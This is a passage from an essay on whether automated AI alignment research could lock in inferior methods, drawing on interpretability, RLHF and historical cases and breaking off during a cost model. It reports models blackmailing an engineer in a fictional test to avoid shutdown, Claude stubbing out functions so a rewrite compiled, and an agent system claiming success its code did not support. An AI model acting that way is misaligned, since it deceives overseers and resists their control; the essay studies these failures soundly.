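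The shared infrastructure has changed along with the methods. During 2026, Neuronpedia, a website where people browse SAE features, added natural language autoencoders, tools for other parts of a network and several newer techniques. A website for inspecting models can stay useful through a change of method more easily than a benchmark that scores SAE features.

### Whether the change came too late

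About seventeen months separated *Towards Monosemanticity* from the negative results. Google DeepMind's team now says it made significant tactical errors in 2024 and would have progressed much faster if it had measured SAEs on practical tasks. The team says that in the first six months after Anthropic's paper, it learned little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable in general. It found designs with lower reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low the error had to be.

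The test that helped change the team's mind used a few thousand prompts and a simple classifier of the kind taught to students. Someone could have run it as soon as SAEs existed for a suitable chat model, so part of the delay looks like an avoidable error, or third-degree path dependence, though a short one. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing critic of the field, thought the disappointing outcome was entirely foreseeable. That is too harsh on this test, whose designers had expected the opposite result for a sensible reason.

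Other critics think the team has overcorrected. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that comparisons with simpler methods favor whatever scores well, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the model. Another commenter on Google DeepMind's post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. This seems a fair objection to requiring every project to show its value within weeks. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with linear probes, because the researchers chose a task where they thought SAEs should have an advantage.

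Switching also caused fairly little disruption, because the team remained an interpretability team, worked on many of the same models and kept most of its skills. Its decision is good evidence that people can stop improving a method that has well-developed tools, but weaker evidence that a laboratory would make a change that delayed a product or made its specialists redundant.

### From reward models to constitutions

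RLHF changed gradually, without such an obvious reversal. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced its modern form in 2017, training simulated robots with a reward model fitted to people's choices between short videos. OpenAI's InstructGPT brought the method to widely used language models in 2022. Developers then replaced one part of the method after another, in an order that varied between companies.

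| Change | What it replaced | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback, 2022 | People as judges of harmful answers | Comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO), 2023 | The separate reward model and reinforcement learning | Preference pairs, the penalty for drift and tests of which answers people prefer |
| Training on written safety policies, 2024 | Human labels as the source of safety training | A model that scores answers, reinforcement learning and safety benchmarks |
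| Training on documents about a constitution, 2026 | Reliance on examples of correct behaviour | Later reinforcement learning and tests of behaviour |

Anthropic's first Constitutional AI experiments still used human judgements of helpfulness. For harmlessness, the model criticised and revised its own answers, and then AI-generated comparisons replaced human ones. A developer could also run DPO on AI-generated comparisons.

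OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024, teaches a model a written safety policy. The model first answers prompts that include the relevant policy and reasons about how it applies. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters the results. Developers then train on the reasoning and answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to recall it. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the second model scores answers against the policy. This part of training doesn't require people to compare pairs of answers, but it still relies on a learned judge whose mistakes the model can exploit.

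Anthropic changed its constitution in January 2026. The earlier version concentrated on explicit principles (Axios, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026), while the new one relies more on judgement in particular situations. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list. The document is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, according to *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026).

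A failure in testing helped motivate the newer training. Anthropic had found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on similar artificial scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about a well-behaved AI reduced misbehaviour more than threefold, even though this material did not resemble the test. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

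### Two readings of the RLHF case

On a favourable reading, this is how a healthy field replaces its methods. Developers had spent heavily on human labels, reward models and reinforcement learning code, yet each of those became optional within a few years. They kept the parts that still worked and changed the source of the training signal when people became too slow or models learned too little from examples. An agent that only kept refining the 2022 recipe would not have made these changes.

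The other reading is that developers kept solving the same problem. They took a model that had learned to predict text, trained it towards behaviour they approved of and checked how it behaved. They could adopt DPO and AI feedback without giving up much. Even the documents about a constitution are training data for the same kind of model. Some researchers now train on similar documents between pretraining and the usual alignment training. This weakens the idea that alignment comes last, but behaviour is still the main evidence of success.

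The second reading describes the sequence better, but it does not establish lock-in. SAEs had a direct competitor in linear probes, and researchers could run both on the same prompts. Post-training has no similar competitor that a laboratory could try on its next large model, so the history cannot show whether developers would reject such a competitor because of what they had already built.

The four changes to RLHF were spread over more than three years. Unlike Anthropic's automated researchers, the people who made them could decide that an old score no longer measured what they cared about. Google DeepMind's team had the same freedom when it stopped judging SAEs by reconstruction error.

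## Cases of lock-in in technology and science, and the disputes over them

Interpretability researchers took about seventeen months to find that a much simpler method could outperform sparse autoencoders. In other fields, people have supposedly kept worse technologies and theories for decades because those came first. Nearly all the well-known examples are disputed, usually over whether the losing option was really better.

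### The QWERTY keyboard

Economists' standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, who spent years rearranging the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars (the metal arms that carry the letters) from jamming. At the start of the 1880s the United States had at most about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and the layout had competitors. One of them, the "Ideal" keyboard, had the home row DHIATENSOR, whose letters can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main manufacturers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

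David's explanation starts with touch typing, which people learned on QWERTY machines from the late 1880s. Employers got more use from a typewriter if many typists knew its keyboard, and typists had more reason to learn a keyboard if many employers owned it. Each new user made QWERTY more attractive to the next. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could change theirs cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm. David concluded that competition had led to "standardization on the wrong system".

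David's candidate for the right system was the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey developed in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. If so, QWERTY would be a very clear case of lock-in.

The Navy result is doubtful, however. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) points out that the Navy's 1944 report was the work of Lieutenant Commander Dvorak, who stood to earn money from the patent. The report also measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' speeds on the first and last days of training, but the QWERTY typists' average speeds over the first four and last four days. If both groups had improved by one word per minute each day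 for twenty days, the report would have shown a gain of 19 words per minute for Dvorak and 16 for QWERTY.

In 1956 Earl Strong tested 20 typists for the US government, found those using the Dvorak layout less accurate, and advised against switching to it. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias.

Galbraith and Kay also defend QWERTY as a design. Sholes's typebars hung in a ring, and neighbouring ones tended to jam when struck in quick succession, so Sholes put letters that rarely occur together in English on neighbouring typebars. Typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would mean striking neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout. This is good evidence that QWERTY suited the machines of the 1870s, but not that it suits keyboards without typebars.

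Galbraith and Kay base their argument about modern keyboards partly on the fact that anyone can now change the layout with software, but hardly anyone does. Software removes the need to replace the keyboard, but users still have to relearn to type, which was always the larger obstacle. David had already noted in 1985 that an Apple computer came with a switch to the Dvorak layout, and he doubted that people would use it much.

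Whether people should switch layouts depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose retraining takes a typist 100 hours, and the typist types for four hours a day. A layout that saves 20% of typing time saves 48 minutes a day and makes up that time in 125 working days. A layout that saves 2% needs 1,250 working days, or about five years. In one model of finger movement that Galbraith and Kay cite, Dvorak has only a slight advantage. If that is right, most people who stay with QWERTY are making a reasonable decision and are not locked in.

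Experiments have not supported the example. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up artificial markets in 2009 and found none that stayed with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). They concluded that the danger of getting stuck with one lies mostly "in the minds of theorists". But participants in a short experiment don't have years of practice to lose by switching.

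A benchmark and the agents that work on it depend on each other somewhat as keyboards and typists did. But a company that owns both can retrain its agents and keep much of the benefit, as the Navy could with its own staff. It also has only one model to retrain, whereas every typist had to learn separately. David's mechanism seems more likely to operate between companies. If every company reports its results on one benchmark, a company that abandons it can no longer show how its methods compare with the others'.

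### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed more likely to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light-water reactors came to dominate although many considered them inferior. In Cowan's account, the US Navy developed them heavily for submarines, and by the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched.

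The Navy chose the design to power submarines, not to produce cheap electricity. A submarine needs a compact reactor, and the Navy had access to the enriched uranium that light-water reactors require. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* describes how Admiral Rickover, who ran the project, developed two designs and kept the pressurised-water reactor because it was more reliable. In 1953 President Eisenhower committed the United States to civilian uses of nuclear energy, and the quickest way to build a power station was to adapt a submarine reactor. The Shippingport station opened in 1957. It was wholly uneconomic, but it established Westinghouse as a supplier, and by the 1960s the company was exporting reactors to Belgium and France.

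Cowan's explanation depends on increasing returns, as Arthur's model does. Suppose each doubling of experience cuts the cost of a reactor by 10%. After four doublings, the sixteenth reactor costs 66% as much as the first. A rival design that is 20% cheaper at equal experience would start at 80%, so nobody would want to buy the first one.

The French programme built light-water reactors on a large scale, but its costs fit this explanation poorly. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Grubler (2010) calls the programme arguably the most successful in any industrialised country, but also describes it as a case of "negative learning", in which costs rise with experience. If costs rose by 5% with each doubling, the sixteenth reactor would cost 122% of the first, and the rival, at 80%, would be much cheaper. Other economists have found that French costs did fall within particular reactor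 models. Still, savings from construction experience probably explain little of light water's dominance. The rest of the explanation would have to come from factors such as suppliers, fuel and regulators' familiarity with the design.

It is also unclear whether the rival was better. Britain chose its own advanced gas-cooled reactor over American light-water designs in the 1960s, and the economist Henderson later judged this one of the government's biggest policy errors. Atomic Insights' *Water vs. Gas Cooled Reactors* explains that the earlier British gas-cooled reactors had to be several times larger than a light-water reactor of the same power, and needed large graphite structures with tight tolerances. Britain's preference also had military origins. Its first reactors made plutonium for bombs, and their designers used graphite because Britain did not yet have a plant to enrich uranium.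 So Britain avoided the alleged lock-in, at great expense, by following a different military programme.

Gas-cooled reactors may yet return. In November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC had never before approved a reactor with a pebble-bed core or one that operators can refuel while it runs. The chemical company Dow has not decided whether to build the plant, which would need a separate operating licence and could start up in the early 2030s. The permit was the third for an advanced reactor in 2026 (NRC, 2026), so the regulator, at least, no longer seems much of an obstacle.

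RLHF has a partly similar history. Companies used it to make chat assistants that people liked, and then relied on much of the same training process for safety. If regulators come to expect the kind of evidence that current methods produce, a laboratory with a different method will have to persuade them as well as its own staff. The resemblance is limited, however, because a power station runs for decades, while laboratories train new models all the time and can change the method for the next one.

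### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) applies a similar argument to AI. A research idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Hooker warns that specialised chips make it increasingly difficult to pursue unusual ideas.

Deep learning was out of favour for a long time. Researchers popularised backpropagation, the standard way to train a network with several layers, in 1986, and by 1989 a group at Bell Labs was using it to read handwritten digits. But training a large network takes an enormous number of multiplications, and ordinary processors could do only a few at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games, could do many. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, researchers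 at Stanford trained one of similar size on three machines with GPUs. AlexNet, a network trained on two GPUs, won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

For more than twenty years, a good idea performed badly largely because researchers tested it on unsuitable machines. Those tests gave people reason to drop it, and many did. This supports Hooker's argument, but AlexNet also needed a collection of more than a million labelled images, which did not exist in the 1980s.

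The same history is a counterexample to permanent lock-in. Deep learning eventually won, using hardware that other people had paid for, because a small group had kept working on neural networks. But one success is poor evidence that good ideas generally recover, because nobody can count the ones that lost and never came back.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) acknowledges that concentrating on whatever suits current hardware also speeds up progress. But it warns that developers may build chips for transformers, the networks behind most language models, and neglect alternatives such as text diffusion that may be better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues, however, that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for machines that are not yet widely available, which creates a market for them.

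Of these cases, the hardware lottery is closest to the first premise, that preparation steers what agents try. A method without ready-made tools will look slow and unreliable in its first comparison, and an agent may wrongly conclude that the idea is bad. But missing software is much easier to supply than a missing chip. Designing a chip takes years, while an agent may be able to write a decent library in days if someone tells it that the idea deserves a fair test.

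### The amyloid hypothesis

In Alzheimer's research, the disputed commitment is to a theory. The brains of people with the disease contain plaques of a protein fragment called amyloid beta. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that the build-up of amyloid starts the disease and leads to neuron death and dementia. They had good reason to think so, because mutations in the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from can cause Alzheimer's in middle age. Researchers later found a rare mutation in the same gene that reduces amyloid production and seems to protect against the disease.

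Drugs based on the hypothesis nevertheless kept failing. The anti-amyloid antibodies bapineuzumab and solanezumab failed in large trials in 2012 and 2016. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in the medical publication STAT that scientists with other theories had struggled for years to get grants, publish papers and find jobs. Several blamed the dominance of amyloid researchers for the lack of a treatment.

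Defenders of the hypothesis replied that the drugs had been given too late in the disease, and that some trials had included people with no amyloid plaques. To critics, this sounded like an excuse to keep a failing theory alive. But later trials selected patients more carefully and used antibodies that removed plaques more effectively, and two of those antibodies worked.

The lecanemab trial, whose results came out in 2022, followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of impairment, patients on the drug got worse by 1.21 points and patients on placebo by 1.66, so the drug group declined 0.45 points, or 27%, less. In a donanemab trial of 1,736 people, whose results came out the following year, the difference was 0.7 points, or 29%.

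These results rule out the view that amyloid was simply the wrong target, but they are modest after thirty years of work. Doctors often consider one or two points the smallest change that matters to a patient. Scans also showed brain swelling in about 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab, though most of those affected had no symptoms. More money for other theories might have produced something better, but in 2019 no other theory had produced a more effective treatment, so researchers had no clearly better option to switch to.

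The approval of a third antibody, aducanumab, resembles the use of reconstruction error to judge SAEs. Plaques are easy to measure on a brain scan, which made it tempting to treat their removal as progress against the disease. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved aducanumab because it removed plaques, although its two main trials gave conflicting results on whether patients benefited and the agency's advisers had voted against it. The manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024.

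Automated researchers could make the same mistake with scores on alignment benchmarks, since it may take years to find out whether those scores predict the behaviour of much more capable systems. The antibody trials also give critics of current alignment methods reason for caution. Someone in 2016 could have cited a long list of failures and confidently declared amyloid a case of lock-in, and they would have been at least partly wrong.

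### What large-scale studies of science have found

Historical cases are easy to select to fit a theory. Two studies avoid this by looking at millions of papers.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to find out what happens to a field's best-known work as the field publishes more. They theorize that a flood of new papers leaves people less time to understand unfamiliar ideas, and that new ideas compete with one another, which makes it hard for any of them to build an audience. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) describes the mechanism slightly differently, with researchers increasingly comparing a new paper with existing paradigms instead of judging it on its own merits.

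The data fit the theory. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field was publishing about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it was publishing about 100,000. Chu and Evans also compared each field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of papers and each d is the number of places a paper has moved. In a list of five papers, ρ is 1 if nothing changes, 0.9 if the top two change places, and −1 if the order reverses. The lists were more stable in years when a field published more papers. New papers in large fields were also less likely to become highly cited or to displace earlier work.

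This is a correlation, and growth may not be the cause. A young field may try many approaches and settle on one that works, which then attracts more researchers. Chu and Evans raise this possibility in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* and say that their analyses cannot rule it out. The list of famous papers could also be stable because those papers are the best ones. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, calls its hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. It argues that new theories have a much harder time gaining acceptance.

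Few people work on alignment, but agents could make the field's output very large. In Anthropic's August experiments alone, agents produced 1,601 methods. If people still have to decide which results matter, they will face the shortage of attention that Chu and Evans describe, and they will notice a method that raises a familiar score much more easily than a new way of thinking about the problem.

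In the other study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% contraction in the range of topics that scientists collectively studied, and with 22% less engagement between scientists.

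The gains for individuals are probably too large to be the effect of AI alone, since ambitious and well-funded scientists may have been the first to adopt it. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and that their method misses AI use that a paper does not mention. They also point out that a narrower focus can help, because more people then replicate and extend the same work. The contraction is some evidence that researchers with a powerful tool move towards the questions it suits, but it is too small to suggest that the field has stopped exploring.

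*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers that adopt AI score higher on two measures of novelty and on both short-term and long-term citations, which seems to contradict the previous finding. Both findings can be true, because this one concerns individual papers and the other concerns the spread of all papers together. If a hundred chemists each apply a new kind of neural network to the same well-documented problem, every paper may contain a new combination while less documented problems go unstudied. Both studies mostly describe scientists who used AI as a tool and chose their own questions, so neither is direct evidence about AI agents that choose which questions to study.

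### How the cases compare

How hard it is to leave a method depends on who bears the burden of switching, whether users must coordinate, how soon the method's failures become apparent, and whether an alternative is available.

| Case | Who bears the switching cost | Whether users must coordinate | How soon failure shows | Whether a rival was available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Typists, or employers who retrain them | Yes, when typists and machine owners are different people | At once, but any loss is small | Yes, with a disputed advantage |
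| Light-water reactors | Utilities, manufacturers and governments | Partly, through suppliers and regulators | After years or decades | Yes, and Britain built it |
| Hardware lottery | Researchers whose ideas do not suit the chips | Yes, with chip designers and programmers | Unsuitable ideas fail quickly, sometimes for the wrong reason | Often, but it performs badly on existing machines |
| Amyloid hypothesis | Funders, drug companies and specialists | Little, though reviewers and funders influence one another | After years of trials | Several theories, but no better treatment |
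| Automated alignment research | Mainly the laboratory | Little within a laboratory, more where several share a benchmark | Perhaps only with much more capable models | Young ones in interpretability, no ready replacement in training |

Amyloid research is the closest overall match to alignment research. A few organisations could have changed direction without waiting for millions of users, but they had a convenient, imperfect measure of what they cared about, their alternatives were undeveloped, and failures took years to appear and had more than one possible explanation. It is not a clear precedent, however, because it remains uncertain whether staying with the amyloid approach was a mistake. The hardware lottery is a better guide to how prepared tools might influence an agent's day-to-day choices.

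QWERTY is the most famous of these cases but the worst comparison for alignment research. Switching keyboard layouts required thousands of separate typists and employers to agree, and a laboratory does not need agreement on that scale to change its methods.

Employers in these fields could not copy people or redirect them all at once. Typists had to retrain one by one, nuclear engineers spent careers on one type of reactor, and an amyloid specialist could not quickly become an expert on inflammation. A laboratory could move five thousand AI agents to a new method in an afternoon. It could also take all of them off an unpopular method just as quickly, whereas neural networks survived decades of unpopularity because a few stubborn people were free to keep working on them.

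## Whether cheap AI labour makes it easier to change methods

The third premise of the lock-in argument is that cheap AI labour does not make it easy enough to change methods in time. A laboratory can reassign its agents in an afternoon, but they can't use a new method until someone has written the code for it, which used to take people months or years. A software project from 2026 provides some of the best evidence against this premise.

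### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a programming language that requires them to free memory by hand, and they kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems before a program can run. But Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the choice of language was "a one-way decision" until very recently. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate its 535,496 lines, and could not have fixed bugs or added features in the meantime.

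In May 2026, about 64 copies of Claude rewrote Bun in Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, notes that this figure seems to leave out the cost of running the tests. Even at several times the price, the rewrite would have been much cheaper than a year without improvements. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so the company had a commercial interest in the rewrite succeeding.

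Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out a guide to translating common patterns, then tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version and two others, which saw none of its reasoning, looked for mistakes. Getting the translated code to compile meant fixing about 16,000 errors. At one point Claude got code to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and Sumner had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop it.

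The agents could work this quickly because they already had tests that did not depend on the old language. Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, and they make over a million checks on the program's behaviour. A team that moved from RLHF to direct preference optimization could also keep its tests, but one that moved from sparse autoencoders to parameter decomposition would need new tests as well as new code.

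Even with such good tests, the code was finished long before it was released. Every test passed when Sumner merged the Rust version into the main project on May 14, but Sumner was not yet confident enough to release it. The team then found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced. One came from a placeholder value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects.

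Bun's developers announced the first stable Rust version in *Bun 1.4* (2026) on August 20, 98 days after the merge. The release also contained many new features, so checks did not take up all of that time. Anthropic had already put the Rust version into its own coding tool, Claude Code, in mid-June. A company can evidently switch sooner when it bears the risk itself and does not need to satisfy outside users first.

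Meanwhile, agents were proposing changes faster than the project could accept or reject them. By Lockwood's count, the project's bot had 1,277 code change requests open on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27. By mid-August the project had over 5,000 open requests from all sources, according to the Bun user Piirainen in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, which also lists release dates that Sumner had announced and missed.

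Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, criticises the quality of Bun's code from before the rewrite in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), Kelley also asks why Bun's tests had not caught the bugs in the Zig version if they are thorough enough to make a million lines of unreviewed code safe.

Tests can show that two programs behave alike in the cases they cover, but that behaviour may still be wrong, and the tests may miss cases nobody thought of. The Rust version inherited an indexing error from the Zig code, which real projects could trigger once the limit on filenames had fallen. Agents could likewise rebuild a laboratory's training pipeline and match every benchmark score while preserving any flaws the benchmarks fail to detect.

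### Cheap trials and agents without careers

Cheap labour also makes it cheaper to find out whether a rival method is any good. In *The Denario project*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) describe a system of AI agents that wrote scientific papers, each taking about 30 minutes and costing about $4. They compare the papers to what a good undergraduate or new graduate student could produce in weeks or a few months. They think such systems are excellent for exploring risky ideas, which researchers tend to avoid when the work may not lead to a publication. Denario ran on models from 2025, and today's agents are much more capable.

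Someone still has to check the results. In one project on ring-shaped molecules called cyclic peptides, Denario's attempts kept failing, and it then produced a paper that reported success, although the code did not contain the solver it needed. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues conclude that a human expert should always check the code and the claims. A thousand papers at $4 each would cost $4,000, but if checking each one took a day, one expert would need about four years.

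They also worry about the opposite mistake, where an agent wrongly dismisses a result as uninteresting and nobody looks at that direction again. This could easily happen to a new alignment method, because new methods often do badly at first. A laboratory that had run a thousand cheap trials might be too confident that it had given every alternative a fair chance.

Another reason to expect easier switching is that agents have no careers invested in a method. Mabrok uses this point to answer what he calls the bootstrap paradox. AI systems learn from existing science, so if existing science is stuck, they might only be able to recombine ideas that are stuck too. Mabrok gives five reasons why this may not be fatal:

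- The literature includes approaches that scientists abandoned, and AI could match them to current problems.
- It also includes failures and unsolved problems, which may show where the current framework is weak.
- AI has no career to protect, no funder to please and no doctorate in one formalism.
- AI can explore formal systems without the associations that make some steps seem unnatural to people.
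- AI could develop a science from a different starting point, such as chemistry based on electron density instead of bonds between atoms.

The third reply is the most relevant to how hard it is to switch methods, and some evidence supports it. When Anthropic's agents were working on jailbreaks, they dropped supervised fine-tuning as soon as preference optimization scored better, and no specialist in fine-tuning had to be persuaded. But Mabrok assumes that AI inherits human knowledge without people's reasons for favouring one approach, which seems too optimistic. Claude's list of ideas for weak-to-strong supervision was already skewed towards a few directions before Anthropic's agents had run any experiments on it. A model can apparently learn a field's preferences from its papers without having the incentives that produced them.

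The people in charge of the agents also still have careers to consider, so a manager who has spent two years building a pipeline may be reluctant to close it, even if the agents using it would switch to another without objecting.

### Whether a more productive method is harder to leave

Mabrok worries that AI could deepen lock-in. If scientists use it mainly to speed up work within existing frameworks, those frameworks become more productive, and scientists give up more by leaving them. He thinks the overwhelming majority of today's research on AI for science uses AI this way.

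The effect of AI labour on switching methods depends on what it speeds up. Suppose again that a rival method would produce 130 units of safety work against the present method's 100, and that switching would use up 20 units, for a net gain of 10. If agents triple the output of both methods, the rival produces 390 units against 300, and the net gain rises to 70, or more if agents also reduce the work of switching. So AI labour that works equally well with any method makes it more attractive to leave a bad one.

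But if the agents triple only the output of the present method, because only that method has tools they can use, the comparison is between 300 and 130, and the rival looks much worse. If building equivalent tools for the rival would take another 40 units, bringing the total needed to switch to 60, the laboratory should still switch, because 390 − 300 − 60 leaves a gain of 30. It would miss that gain if it compared the methods while only one had tools. Mabrok's argument is therefore good against tools that serve a single method, but weak against cheap labour in general.

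As one remedy, Mabrok proposes AI tools that translate a body of results from one formalism into another, so that scientists can see which difficulties belong to the problem and which come from the language they use to describe it. These tools would directly reduce the effort of switching paradigms. He also notes that switching can take more effort than the improvement justifies, which would explain why declining research programmes can last so long, but staying with a programme for that reason is not lock-in.

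Prepared tools may not keep their advantage for long anyway, because Hobbhahn expects stronger systems to leave almost all of them "bitter-lessoned". The term comes from an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. Hobbhahn values the tools only for the head start they give.

If Hobbhahn is right, the strongest agents will treat today's SAE libraries much as a modern programmer treats a library from the 1990s, so the risk of lock-in would be greatest before those agents arrive. Hobbhahn expects agents that can handle well-defined four-hour projects, but whose own ideas are hit-and-miss, to come well before agents that can work for months on loosely defined problems. The earlier agents can make heavy use of prepared tools but may not notice when the tools are the wrong ones.

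A tool can also affect models after people stop using it. Under Hobbhahn's plan, the early tools help shape the first generation of models, which then helps align the second. If the tools missed some kind of deception, the first generation might be deceptive in that way while it helped align the second, and deleting the tools would not correct the models.

### Costs other than code

Cheap AI labour helps most with execution, such as writing code, which is only part of changing methods. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026), a survey of research by people and AI agents working together, uses Kuhn's ideas to distinguish solving puzzles within a paradigm from exploring a new one. Solving puzzles requires reliable execution and a good record of what has been done. Exploring a new paradigm requires a broader search for concepts. It also requires ways to establish whether a speculative idea is feasible,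 whether evidence could refute it, and whether it holds up later.

Two researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that AI systems could easily generate large numbers of ideas, and that the challenge would be telling the good ones from the bad.

Researchers evaluating a new alignment method may first have to work out how to measure its effects. Chen and colleagues note that researchers must choose benchmark tasks again for each model, because tasks become too easy as models improve. They did not test whether their agents' improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. These problems affect established methods too, but researchers already have some experience of how scores for those methods relate to later behaviour, which they would have to gain from scratch for a new measure.

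Other people also need reason to trust a method that scores well. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI research focuses on average performance, whereas alignment researchers should look for the worst case and invite several teams to replicate a result and try to find where it fails. Agents could speed up the replications. But teams that all used the same model might share its blind spots, so the laboratory would probably still need people, or at least models from other companies.

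Hobbhahn expects most arguments that a model is safe to release to rest on a stack of assumptions that depend on one another. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe because it behaved well in tests and probably did not recognise them as tests. If a new training method makes models better at recognising tests, the company has to rework the whole argument, along with any published safety framework that relies on it. Agents could draft the new documents overnight, but that may not help much, because the company would still need people to judge the new argument. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

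Agents also can't create computing power. Limits on computing power came up in 11 of the same interviews, although some participants saw them as an engineering problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that limited computing power for experiments could hold back progress if computing power and model capabilities are strong complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other.

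How much this matters depends on the method. The 1,601 short training runs by Chen and colleagues' agents took roughly 800 GPU-hours. If researchers could test a method only by training a large model on a thousand GPUs for a day, a single trial would take 24,000 GPU-hours, thirty times as much. The laboratory would have to take that time from work on its products or from its existing safety methods. Hobbhahn thinks safety staff should build support for this within the company early.

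*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that automated alignment research depends mainly on institutional capacity, and that structural barriers limit it more than a lack of intelligence does. The paper criticises the assumption that a shortage of capability limits alignment research, so that the research will speed up as AI systems become more capable and more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

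The paper is about automating alignment research in general, but its argument applies even more strongly to changes of method, since an institution that struggles to check familiar work will probably find unfamiliar work harder to check. Bun is consistent with this argument, because Sumner could decide within days to replace the whole project's language and already had a test suite that people had built up over years. Few AI companies could, or should, change how they align their main model on one engineer's judgement.

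These obstacles may shrink. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, points out that difficulties with evaluation slow many kinds of valuable automation, including capabilities research, so companies have good reason to work on them. But he adds that mistakes may matter less in other fields, and that if AI research accelerates rapidly, solutions could come too late to be much use for alignment.

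### When a rival is worth testing

A simple model with invented numbers helps to show which of these costs matter most. A laboratory should test a rival method if

p(r(W − D)g − F) > T

where p is the probability that the rival is better, r is the number of experimental runs a month, and g is the gain per run compared with the present method. W is the number of months in which the results can still make a difference, and D is the number of months it takes to validate the rival. F is the switching cost and T is the cost of the test, both in the same units of safety work as g. The laboratory gets the benefit only in the W − D months that remain after validation.

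In the following cases p is 0.05, W is 12 and g is 0.1. The expected gain is the left-hand side of the formula.

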